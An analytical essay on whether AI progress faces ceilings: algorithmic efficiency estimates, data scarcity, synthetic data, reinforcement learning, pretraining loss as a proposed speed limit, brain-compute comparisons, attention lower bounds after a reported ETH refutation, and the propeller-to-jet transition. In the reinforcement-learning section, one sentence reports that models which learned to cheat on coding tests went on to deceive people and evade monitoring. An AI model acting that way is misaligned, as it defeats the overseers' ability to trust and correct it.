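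Byrnes thinks the history of language models favours the first view. He estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, add up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. He allows up to threefold for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5-fold for the other components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and twofold for what they missed. Engineers also make software run better on particular chips, but he argues that these gains have a ceiling too, because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip or store a number in less than one bit.

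Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, and seven years later nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, improvements to the learning method 5, and better use of the chips 2.5. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit, so they show only that his account is possible.

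He admits that he has never trained a language model, and he excludes several important advances from the tenfold limit. Some of these advances let models handle much longer texts, and he could not find a way to measure their value. Engineers made them within the transformer design, so if these advances are worth a lot, the design had more room for improvement in 2018 than his figure suggests.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) offers theoretical support for Byrnes's view. It proposes that basic features of today's language models fix the exponents of their scaling laws, while details of the design and the data change only the coefficients. In this theory, the reducible loss is inversely proportional to the sixth root of computation (an exponent of 0.167). A refinement that lowers the coefficient by 10% would then save 47% of the computation at every scale, because 0.9⁶ is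 about 0.53. Only a model from a different class would have a different exponent. But Liu and Gore call this a hypothesis that needs more testing, and measured exponents still vary. The Chinchilla study found 0.154, and Gundlach and colleagues found 0.093 with different text.

People who build the largest models tend to describe many improvements, most of them small. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds many gains of about 1.2-fold, some of about twofold and an occasional one of about tenfold. He guessed that together they amounted to about fourfold a year. Byrnes objects that seven years at that rate would produce a 16,000-fold gain, which he finds unbelievable for work on a single architecture. He suspects that Amodei counts some improvements twice, as when engineers restore efficiency that a company lost by connecting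 more chips. But Amodei was guessing the current rate, which may have been lower in earlier years.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that the field had produced more than 40 innovations and that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six. The commenter listed many from recent Chinese models, including Muon, a method for adjusting parameters that may by itself give about a twofold gain. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the team knew of these advances and considered them important, but the paper covered only the period up to 2023. The ablations therefore cannot show that the supply of refinements has run out.

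Gundlach has since measured progress another way, using a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The text and the approximate size of the model stay the same, so entrants can improve only the method. Gundlach estimates that the computation needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026. Over seven years that comes to roughly 30-fold, about three times the limit Byrnes set. Most of the gain came from changes within the transformer design, many of them small, so the long tail exists at least for small models. Some of the tricks suit only this contest and probably won't work on larger models. Gundlach also thinks the original experiments missed some innovations, because they imply a 2.85-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, while the contest implies a 6.8-fold gain over the same period.

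Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found slower progress at a similar scale. They trained networks by published recipes from 2019 to 2025 and scored them on simple tests of knowledge and reasoning. Better training text gave the larger gain. Excluding that gain, the newest recipe needed 3.7 times less computation than the oldest, an improvement of about 1.24-fold a year. But they warn against concluding that work on model design mattered little, because many changes keep large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A small experiment would not show the benefit of such a change, even though a large run might fail without it.

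At small scale, the long tail of smaller improvements and the change of architecture contributed similar gains. The transformer contributed more only in large models, where its gain of several hundred times or more is extrapolated from small ones. A new approach also doesn't always require a new architecture. The developers of reasoning models kept the transformer and changed what they trained it to do. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this move was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training computation, though reasoning models cost more to run.

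## Is running out of text a limit on AI or on one way of training it?

Language models learn to predict text in a stage called pretraining. Under the Chinchilla rule, the amount of text needed rises with the square root of the training computation. Fivefold growth in computation each year therefore requires roughly 2.2 times as much text each year, and people don't write fast enough to supply it.

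In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the growth of training sets with an estimate of all the public text people have written. They found that if the trend continued, models would be training on roughly the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that there is only one internet. He concluded that "Pretraining as we know it will unquestionably end" (quoted in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*).

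The first year of that window is nearly over, and progress in pretraining seems to have sped up. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he calls it log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token. A recent model had a loss of about 0.76, or 47%. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

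The test text was a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and newer models train more heavily on code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but doubts that he is right. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company found more text, used it better or trained larger models. Even so, the figures are evidence against the idea that pretraining had already reached its limit.

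### What the wall is made of

The scaling law behind the Chinchilla rule shows where a shortage of text would be felt:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N and D again stand for parameters and tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. A larger model shrinks the middle term, and more text shrinks the last one. If D stops growing, even an infinitely large model cannot reduce its loss below E + B/Dᵝ.

This is a limit only under four conditions:

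- People must have written the text.
- The model reads it about once.
- It learns by predicting the next token.
- It gets no more out of each token than present models do.

All four are facts about how companies have trained models so far, and researchers have tried to relax each of them.

### Getting more from the same text

The simplest remedy for a shortage of text is to train on the same text again. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same data were almost as good as new data, but that the gains from further passes shrank quickly. If the need for text grows 2.2-fold a year, four passes postpone the shortage by less than two years.

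Companies could also use less text for the same computation. They train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, up to 100 times as much for leading models by Patel and Han's estimate, because small models are cheaper to run. Since computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, a company at that extreme could return to the rule by training a model ten times larger on a tenth as much text. The larger model would cost about ten times as much to run.

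*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how far training can improve when text is fixed and computation is unlimited. The researchers trained networks on several passes through only 200 million tokens. With enough regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training text, the loss kept falling as the network grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks lowered the loss further. To compare methods, the researchers fitted a curve to each method's results and used it to estimate the loss the method would approach with unlimited computation. The best combination of methods needed 5.17 times less data than their baseline.

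An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but a single network an eighth of its size, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit. In a separate test on mathematical text, the study's methods were 17.5 times more data-efficient than ordinary continued training. According to its scaling laws, the savings should persist with more data. But GPT-2's training set was already about 45 times larger than the study's in 2019, so applying this prediction to current models requires a large extrapolation.

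A model can also consult its training text after training. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang and colleagues (2026) let models look up passages from their training data. This improved results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, about as much as using five times more computation for pretraining. The gain suggests that the models had not absorbed everything useful from the text during training.

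Each of these methods has a limited effect. By the arithmetic above, a fivefold saving in data offsets about two years of growth. The savings also overlap, because the figure of 5.17 already includes repeated passes.

### Text written by models

The supply of synthetic data, which is text written by models, is not fixed. *Synthetic data powering pretraining*, a set of lecture slides from 2026, traces its use in Microsoft's Phi models. Phi-1, from 2023, had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 7 billion tokens of textbook-style material from another model. It solved 50.6% of the problems in a standard programming test, rivalling models ten times its size. A year later, about 40% of Phi-4's training text, some 400 billion tokens, came from models. Phi-4 beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics.

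The best-known failure is model collapse. When researchers train each new model on the previous model's output, rare words and facts gradually disappear and the text degenerates. The slides cite a 2024 study which found that mixing in real data prevents this. They also cite a comparison of synthetic texts in which rephrased web pages did no harm, but invented textbook material made models worse when it formed a large share of the training set.

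*Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, a post on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, cites BeyondWeb, a project that reports 7.7 times faster training on systematically rephrased web documents. But a rephrased page contains no new facts. It probably helps because the model is trained on each fact in several forms, so it learns more from the same human original. When a large model writes training text for a small one, the small one learns what the large one learned from people, which does little for whoever is training the largest model. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and they consider its value a crucial open question.

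### Learning from attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model learns by attempting problems rather than by predicting the next token of existing text. A program checks each answer, and training makes successful approaches more likely. The developer needs problems and a way to check the answers, and the model generates the rest of the training data.

Results from before 2026 show how much this can add. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared pretraining losses with scores for overall ability. The Chinese outlet 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives these figures from his article:

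| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to the reasoning model o3. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

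Don't Worry About the Vase observes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely moved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, so nearly all the progress came from stages of training after pretraining. Sutskever spoke in the middle of this plateau. A shortage of text may not have caused it, because companies were also choosing smaller models. According to *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, GPT-4o and its rivals of mid-2024 were 4 to 8 times smaller than GPT-4. The larger GPT-4.5 did reach a lower loss.

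Reinforcement learning has its own drawback, which is sparse feedback. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* contrasts this with the earlier period, when scaling up pretraining a millionfold brought much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

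The method also works best where a computer can check the result. A computer can run tests on a program, but no such test exists for whether a history essay is perceptive or a business plan is wise. Developers can ask people or other models to grade such work, but this costs more and is less reliable. Even computer checks can have flaws that let models cheat. Anthropic found in 2025 that models which had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring, as 极客慢生活 also reports.

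### Better data or more data?

The machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters credit to better algorithms comes from better data. Millidge's main example is a pair of open models, Llama 2 and the newer Qwen3, which have almost the same architecture and training set-up, though Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained on mostly unselected web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at the abilities that developers test. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child drilled for an exam since birth.

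Millidge admits that the essay rests on experience in the field and offers no detailed evidence. To get some, he proposes training old and new designs on old and new data, using the same amount of computation. Patel and Han's comparison of training recipes is close to this experiment. In their tests, better data gave a 12-fold gain and the recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain, and the two gains were largely independent. But the models were small, and careful data selection probably matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

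Most of the collections Patel and Han compared were selections from the same crawl of the web, so developers got much more out of text they already had. This weakens, in one respect, the claim that a shortage of data will limit AI. But the gains from better selection must eventually run out. If selection was the main source of past gains, software progress could slow even while researchers keep finding better architectures.

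Developers can also pay for new data. Millidge describes companies hiring doctors and scientists to write questions with worked answers, and building exact copies of popular websites for agents to practise on. In 2025 two firms that supply such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around a billion dollars. The supply depends on money and expert time rather than the size of the internet. Millidge doubts that anyone could cover every human skill this way, and takes the need for so much specially made data as a sign that the models still lack the core of learning. That moved Millidge slightly towards expecting AGI later.

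Most of the progress in data that Millidge describes came from choosing text better or generating it specifically for training. A forum user who reposted the essay concluded that progress would slow once data ran out between 2028 and 2031. That would follow if progress in data meant collecting more text.

### What the loss floor measures

Even with unlimited text, the formula leaves E, which is an estimate of how unpredictable the text is, not a limit on intelligence. No reader, however clever, can work out the digits that follow "my phone number is". The Chinchilla study put E at 1.69 per token. At that level, predicting the next token would be about as uncertain, on average, as choosing among 5.4 equally likely tokens.

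The estimate depends on the text and on how developers cut it into tokens, which is one reason Gundlach and colleagues arrived at 1.9. It also comes from extending a curve to infinite size. If present designs could never learn some pattern in language, that pattern would be counted as unpredictable, and a different design might get below the supposed floor.

Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, offers a way to interpret the distance to the floor. Lowering the loss is equivalent to lengthening the time a model can pass for human under questioning. Roughly:

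length of text before an ideal judge can tell ∝ 1/(loss − E)

Halving the gap between the loss and its floor doubles the length, so a small drop in loss matters more when the floor is near. The length measures how well a model imitates the people who wrote the text, not how well it solves problems. Assuming the scaling law held, Liu estimated in January 2024 that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output.

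According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), by November 2026 Pachocki could report groundbreaking mathematical results from a model with a loss of about 0.76. A model can solve an open problem without writing exactly as a mathematician would. Pachocki also notes that written reasoning, which helps models solve such problems, does not lower their loss.

A capable model can have a terrible loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

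### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki proposed loss as a yardstick for slowing AI development. Developers would agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In Pachocki's view, the other training methods mostly draw on intelligence that comes from pretraining. According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki concedes four difficulties: laboratories' figures are hard to compare, loss does not correspond to results on practical tests, it misses advances made outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

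Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that reinforcement learning does not affect it at all. Lorica reports that Anthropic expects a limit on pretraining to give laboratories a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, despite its own risks, and time to find better ways to train.

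A limit on loss, like a shortage of text, would hold pretraining back while other methods continued to improve. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would remain if pretraining stopped improving. He took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to the loss of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. With loss held fixed, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so about half of the progress did not need better pretraining. The statistical range is 35% to 75%, and the result hardly changed when he measured loss on web text instead of code.

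Ivanov warns that the figure may not apply to the leading closed models, or if pretraining stops improving. Companies would then put more effort into the remaining methods, which could raise the rate. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. The rate could also fall, because reinforcement learning builds on what pretraining provides. Millidge points out that reinforcement learning began to work only once models could solve some of the problems unaided, since a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from.

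## Is there a known floor to the computation that learning needs?

Landauer could calculate a minimum energy for erasing a bit because every erasure lowers the memory's entropy by the same known amount. No known formula gives the minimum computation needed to learn a language or a profession. A minimum must exist, since a given stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and one of them must learn best. But because nobody can calculate it, people who estimate how much better software could get compare today's models with the human brain, the only other system that learns languages and professions.

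### How Forethought gets to 12 orders of magnitude

Forethought estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 OOMs. The estimate has three steps:

1. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. Over 30 years, or roughly a billion seconds, that is 10¹⁵ operations a second.
2. A model called GPT-6 takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train. Forethought wrote this in March 2025, before the model existed, and assumed that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If an operation in the model is as useful as one in the brain, people learn with 100,000 times less computation, so software can improve by at least 5 OOMs.
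3. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's add another 4 to 10 OOMs, a range that Forethought takes from Davidson and Houlden. The total is 9 to 15 OOMs, and the midpoint is 12.

The models of 2026 probably used less computation than the second step assumes. OpenAI released GPT-6 this year, but any estimate of its training computation has to extend a trend. GPT-4 took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. If the largest training runs have since grown fivefold a year, the average rate Epoch AI finds, they reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. The gap to a human lifetime is then 3.6 OOMs instead of 5, and the midpoint of the whole estimate falls to between 10 and 11.

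The calculation measures headroom from whichever model it starts with, so the result grows by one order of magnitude each time a company uses ten times as much computation, even if the floor stays the same. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that learning needs more computation than Forethought believed.

### Is an operation in a model worth one in a brain?

A compute-equivalent gain requires both systems to reach the same result, but a person and a language model do not. The best agents on the Remote Labor Index can do projects from more trades than any one person practises, but they still fall short of professionals on most projects. Forethought assumes as a rough guide that a model's operations are worth as much as the brain's, but says they might be worth more or less.

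What a model learns may well be worth more than what a person learns, because the model learns from far more material. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 6 × 10¹⁴ tokens. Someone who read 300 words a minute, day and night, for 30 years would read about 5 billion words, over 100,000 times less. Part of the model's extra computation therefore gives it a breadth of knowledge that no person has. A forecaster who values that breadth should treat the gap as smaller than 5 OOMs, but one who only wants a machine that can do a particular job has less reason to, since people learn jobs without it. But the person also learned to see, walk and handle objects, which the model did not.

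The figure for the brain is uncertain too. Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so the count depends on how much of their activity a computer would have to copy. A brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses. If each one handles about one signal a second, and each signal counts as one operation, the brain does 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 10²³ in 30 years. In Cannell's calculation for a GPU system, every connection strength was used 100 times a second, which would give 10²⁵ operations over the same period. If the chemistry inside each synapse also matters, the total is higher.

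| Computation in a human lifetime | OOMs below a run of 10²⁹ FLOP | OOMs below a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 6 | 4.6 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (Forethought's figure) | 5 | 3.6 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 | 2.6 |

Another objection is that the calculation starts at birth. A model begins with random parameters, but a baby has a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and the 10²⁴ FLOP figure leaves that out. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, which is about one bit for every 16,000 synapses. That is far too little to store learned connection strengths. It can store a plan for the brain and some rules for learning, which resemble the design of a network more than its training. Nobody counts the research that led to the transformer as part of the computation in a training run, so leaving out evolution seems fair when estimating how little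 computation learning could need, but it is not fair when estimating how soon anyone will find learning rules as good as the brain's.

Forethought's estimate of 4 to 10 OOMs beyond the brain is a judgement. It argues that people spend little of their lives in focused study, that the brain is "severely undertrained", and that evolution was a blind search constrained by biology. The gain from focused study can be roughly estimated. Someone who spends 1,000 hours a year in class for 15 years spends about 6% of their first 30 years there. Even if they learned nothing the rest of the time, removing that time would cut the computation by a factor of 17, or 1.2 OOMs.

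The brain also has about 100,000 synapses for every second of those 30 years, while the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind fitted to transformers with plenty of text, calls for 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a smaller brain with more experience could learn as much with less computation. But when text is scarce, a very large network can be the better choice, as the experiments with only 200 million tokens showed, so the brain's size may be what lets it learn from so few examples. There is no comparable calculation for better algorithms. The range of 4 to 10 OOMs covers a factor of a million, and there is no particular reason to favor its midpoint.

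### What a brain on 20 watts establishes

We can estimate the brain's energy use without deciding how to count its operations. At about 20 watts, it uses 2 × 10¹⁰ joules in 30 years, or 5,300 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $530 at 10 cents each. A training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, on chips three times as efficient as an H100 and running at full speed, would take about 10¹⁵ joules, some 50,000 times as much as the brain uses in those 30 years.

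This ratio reflects both hardware and software, and how much to attribute to each depends partly on how close the brain is to the physical limits on energy use, which is disputed. The brain still shows that physics permits a system to learn everything a person learns on 20 watts and from a few billion words at most, so the floor for human abilities can't be higher than that. It provides no evidence of how much lower the floor might be, and it doesn't show how to make a chip that does as well.

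### What computer scientists have proved

A floor could also come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how many steps problems require, but the proofs needed are very hard to find. Such a proof, called a lower bound, shows that no program can solve a problem in fewer than a certain number of steps. Among problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, no one has proved that even one needs circuits that grow faster than in proportion to the input (Chukhin 2026, *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*). Just reading the input already takes a number of steps proportional to its length.

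Researchers therefore turn to conditional lower bounds, which hold if some conjecture is true. The ones closest to AI concern the transformer's attention layers. In such a layer, each token has a query vector q, a key vector k and a value v. For token i the layer gives a weighted average of all the values:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) vⱼ ÷ Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ)

Computing self-attention directly means comparing every query with every key. A text of n tokens needs n² comparisons, so a million tokens need a trillion. Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, proved that no method can be much faster on every input unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false.

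SETH is about a logic puzzle called k-SAT, which sets conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition specifies values for up to k of the variables and holds if at least one of them has the value specified for it. The task is to determine whether any setting of the variables meets all the conditions. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. SETH states that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which k-SAT needs 2^((1−ε)n) steps, which would mean that no method does much better than trying every setting when k is large. The weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that 3-SAT needs 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε > 0.

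A chain of translations leads from this puzzle to attention:

1. Split the variables of a puzzle into two halves and list every setting of each half. For each setting, write a vector with one entry per condition: 0 if the setting already meets that condition and 1 if it doesn't.
2. A setting of the first half and one of the second solve the puzzle together if no condition has a 1 in both vectors. Such vectors are called orthogonal. In an example from *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026), the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) are orthogonal, so between them the two settings meet all three conditions.
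3. Each list has 2^(n/2) vectors, so checking all pairs takes 2ⁿ steps. A program that found orthogonal pairs in time m^1.9 for lists of length m, instead of m², would solve the puzzle in 2^(0.95n) steps, which SETH forbids.
4. Duman Keles and colleagues turned the search for an orthogonal pair into a search for a pair whose product is at least some whole number t. They used the vectors as queries and keys, scaled up by C = 2 ln m. If no pair reaches t, the sum of exponentials for each query is at most m × exp(C(t−1)). If one does, some sum is at least exp(Ct), which is m times larger. A fast way to compute attention would therefore reveal whether the pair exists.

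The fourth step, as given here, leaves out the division in the formula for attention. With the division, the result covers exact computation and small relative errors, but not small absolute errors. *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) covers small absolute errors for vectors with about log n entries. A program can approximate attention in almost linear time if all the entries are much smaller than √(log n). If they are about that large, SETH rules out any real improvement on n² time.

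### The refutation of October 2026

On 28 October, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, reported on their blog, the big news of the week was that OpenAI had announced a proof that ETH is false. Anthropic published its own refutation the same week. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms for any fixed k:

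2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute both ETH and SETH. Anthropic's algorithm counts the solutions instead of searching for one. It rewrites the count as a sum of positive and negative terms, picks an efficient order of calculation for each term, and repeats this on the smaller problems that result. OpenAI's algorithm uses a similar idea. By November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary refutation, which *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites.

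The theorems about attention are still correct, but they assume SETH, which is false, so as stated they no longer rule anything out. Most of the argument survives because only its starting assumption failed. SETH implied that orthogonal vectors has no fast program, and refuting SETH does not provide one. Chukhin notes that the conjecture that this problem takes nearly quadratic time is still open. The best known program for vectors of length c log n runs in n^(2−1/O(log c)) time, so its advantage over checking every pair shrinks as the vectors get longer.

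The result of Duman Keles and colleagues still holds if we assume the orthogonal-vectors conjecture instead, because their proof starts from orthogonal vectors. Alman and Song relied on the hardness of finding near neighbours, which had also been derived from orthogonal vectors, so their bound should hold under the same assumption. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026), written after the refutation, derives quadratic hardness for attention directly from the conjecture, provided that the length of the vectors grows with the text, however slowly.

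It is unclear how much confidence the conjecture deserves. Its main support used to be SETH. The remaining evidence is that many people have looked for a faster program and failed, which was also the evidence for SETH. Related conjectures were refuted in the same few weeks. One held that finding three numbers that sum to zero in a list of n takes about n² steps, and Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams reduced that to n^1.9992. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, refuted another with a proof that came almost entirely from AI. Some of the known bounds for orthogonal vectors had depended on that hypothesis.

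Researchers have looked for replacement assumptions. Brunner and colleagues use a hypothesis from 1990 that rules out only running times such as 2^(n^0.99). It preserves many results about very hard problems, with slightly smaller exponents, but it is far too weak for attention, where the question is whether the exponent is 2 or 1.9. A version of SETH with no limit on the length of each condition also remains open. By the splitting argument above, it would still imply that orthogonal vectors takes quadratic time when the vectors are long. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* proposes an assumption that would imply the same for shorter vectors, but researchers have had only weeks to try to refute it.

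Chukhin has proved part of the conjecture without any assumptions. The proof covers circuits made of AND and OR gates in a fixed number of layers, which can check every pair. With three layers, such a circuit needs about n² wires. But these circuits are very bad at arithmetic. They need exponentially many gates even to tell whether a list contains an odd number of ones. Fischer observes that all the recent refutations used algebra, with terms that cancel. The proof therefore rules out the obvious methods but not the algebraic methods used in those refutations.

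### A lost lower bound is not a faster program

None of the October results makes a transformer run faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every setting on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that Anthropic's approach offers no gain over the best earlier methods below about 2^6000 variables. For comparison, the observable universe has around 2^266 atoms. The new program for finding three numbers that sum to zero is nearer to practical sizes, but on a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 2% smaller than n².

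Huang and Chen do have a faster program for attention that does not depend on the refutation. For n tokens and vectors of fixed length d, it takes about n^(2−2/(⌊d/2⌋+1)) steps. That is almost linear when each vector has two or three numbers and n^1.5 when it has six or seven. Transformers commonly use vectors of 128 numbers, for which the exponent is 1.97. On a million tokens, this would reduce the number of steps by a factor of about 1.5, but the formula omits other factors that would probably cancel the gain.

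Even a proof that attention takes quadratic time would not establish a minimum amount of computation for learning. It would apply only to programs that compute attention accurately for every input, including inputs designed to be hard. A developer could avoid the limit by accepting errors, keeping the matrix entries small enough for Alman and Song's fast method, or using a network without attention, such as the xLSTM.

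## What happened when earlier technologies reached their ceilings?

Since nobody can calculate how much computation learning needs, people who argue about AI's ceiling often turn to history. Pessimists cite technologies that levelled off, and optimists cite technologies whose successors kept progress going. Both have real examples. In many of them, someone calculated the ceiling in advance, so we can check which of the calculation's premises held.

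### Propellers and jets

A propeller blade moves forward with the aeroplane while it spins, so its tip travels faster than the plane. When the tip nears the speed of sound, drag rises sharply and the blade loses lift. Designers could use gears to turn the blades more slowly than the engine, and Time magazine reported that the B-29 bomber's 16-foot propellers turned at a third of engine speed. But gearing doesn't reduce the part of the tip's speed that comes from the plane's forward motion.

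The engines were also getting unwieldy. Invention & Technology's *The Jet Plane Is Born* describes an Italian racer that set a record of 440 miles per hour in 1934 with two 12-cylinder engines back to back. In April 1939 a Messerschmitt reached 469, a gain of less than 7% in five years. No piston-engined plane beat that record for 30 years.

By then a few engineers were working on a replacement. The historian Edward Constant, in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), called their reason a "presumptive anomaly". Propellers still worked well at the speeds planes flew, but aerodynamic theory implied that they would fail at higher speeds and that a different engine would do better. Frank Whittle, an officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, applied for a patent on a turbojet in 1930. In his engine, a compressor squeezes the incoming air and burning fuel heats it. The hot gas drives a turbine,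 which turns the compressor, and then leaves as a jet.

Other experts had calculated that jets would never work. Edgar Buckingham of the US Bureau of Standards estimated in *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes* (1923) that at 250 miles per hour a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller for the same useful power. The calculation included two steps that show how the answer depends on speed:

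thrust = thrust at rest × (1 − 15/16 × flying speed ÷ jet speed)

useful power = thrust × flying speed

A jet engine burns fuel at the same rate however fast the plane flies, so if the exhaust is much faster than the plane, doubling the flying speed nearly doubles the useful power from the same fuel. At 500 miles per hour, the jet's disadvantage in fuel use would have shrunk from a factor of four to little more than two, even against a propeller that lost no efficiency at that speed. Buckingham noted the trend and limited his verdict to "such flying speeds as are now in prospect".

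Buckingham's other weak premise was that turbine-driven blowers could not compress the air enough, so the calculation used a piston compressor with its own motor. *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a chapter from a NASA history, adds that Buckingham expected aircraft turbines to be as heavy as those in factories. The chapter finds no fault with the analysis based on these assumptions.

The main American aeronautics laboratory, at Langley in Virginia, accepted Buckingham's conclusion for over a decade. When a naval officer proposed a gas-turbine jet in the 1920s, one of the laboratory's engine specialists called the idea "impracticable". In January 1939 the aerodynamicist Eastman Jacobs ordered a new calculation for planes flying at 500 miles per hour, and by April 1940 the laboratory's engineers agreed that jets were worth testing. They chose a hybrid in which a piston engine drove a fan inside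 a duct, and worked on it until 1943 without knowing how far the turbojet had advanced in Europe.

British officials also misjudged the turbojet. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain*, an official report of March 1937 rated it uncompetitive, and Whittle's first engine ran the following month. Germany flew the first jet aircraft, the Heinkel He 178, on 27 August 1939.

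Today I Found Out's *Who Invented the Jet Engine?* gives the Heinkel jet's top speed on its first flight as 598 kilometres per hour (372 miles per hour), about a fifth slower than the Messerschmitt's record. Comparing the two technologies by their results in the summer of 1939 would therefore have favoured the propeller. In November 1945 a British jet, the Gloster Meteor, set an official record of 606 miles per hour, 29% faster than the best piston-engined plane.

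### What the airspeed record measures

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten essay about people who expect AI progress to flatten, the blogger Scott Alexander uses the later history of airspeed as an example. In his account, each kind of engine improved until it reached its fundamental limits, and then a better kind replaced it. The last kind, ramjets, reached its limit at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, and nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better.

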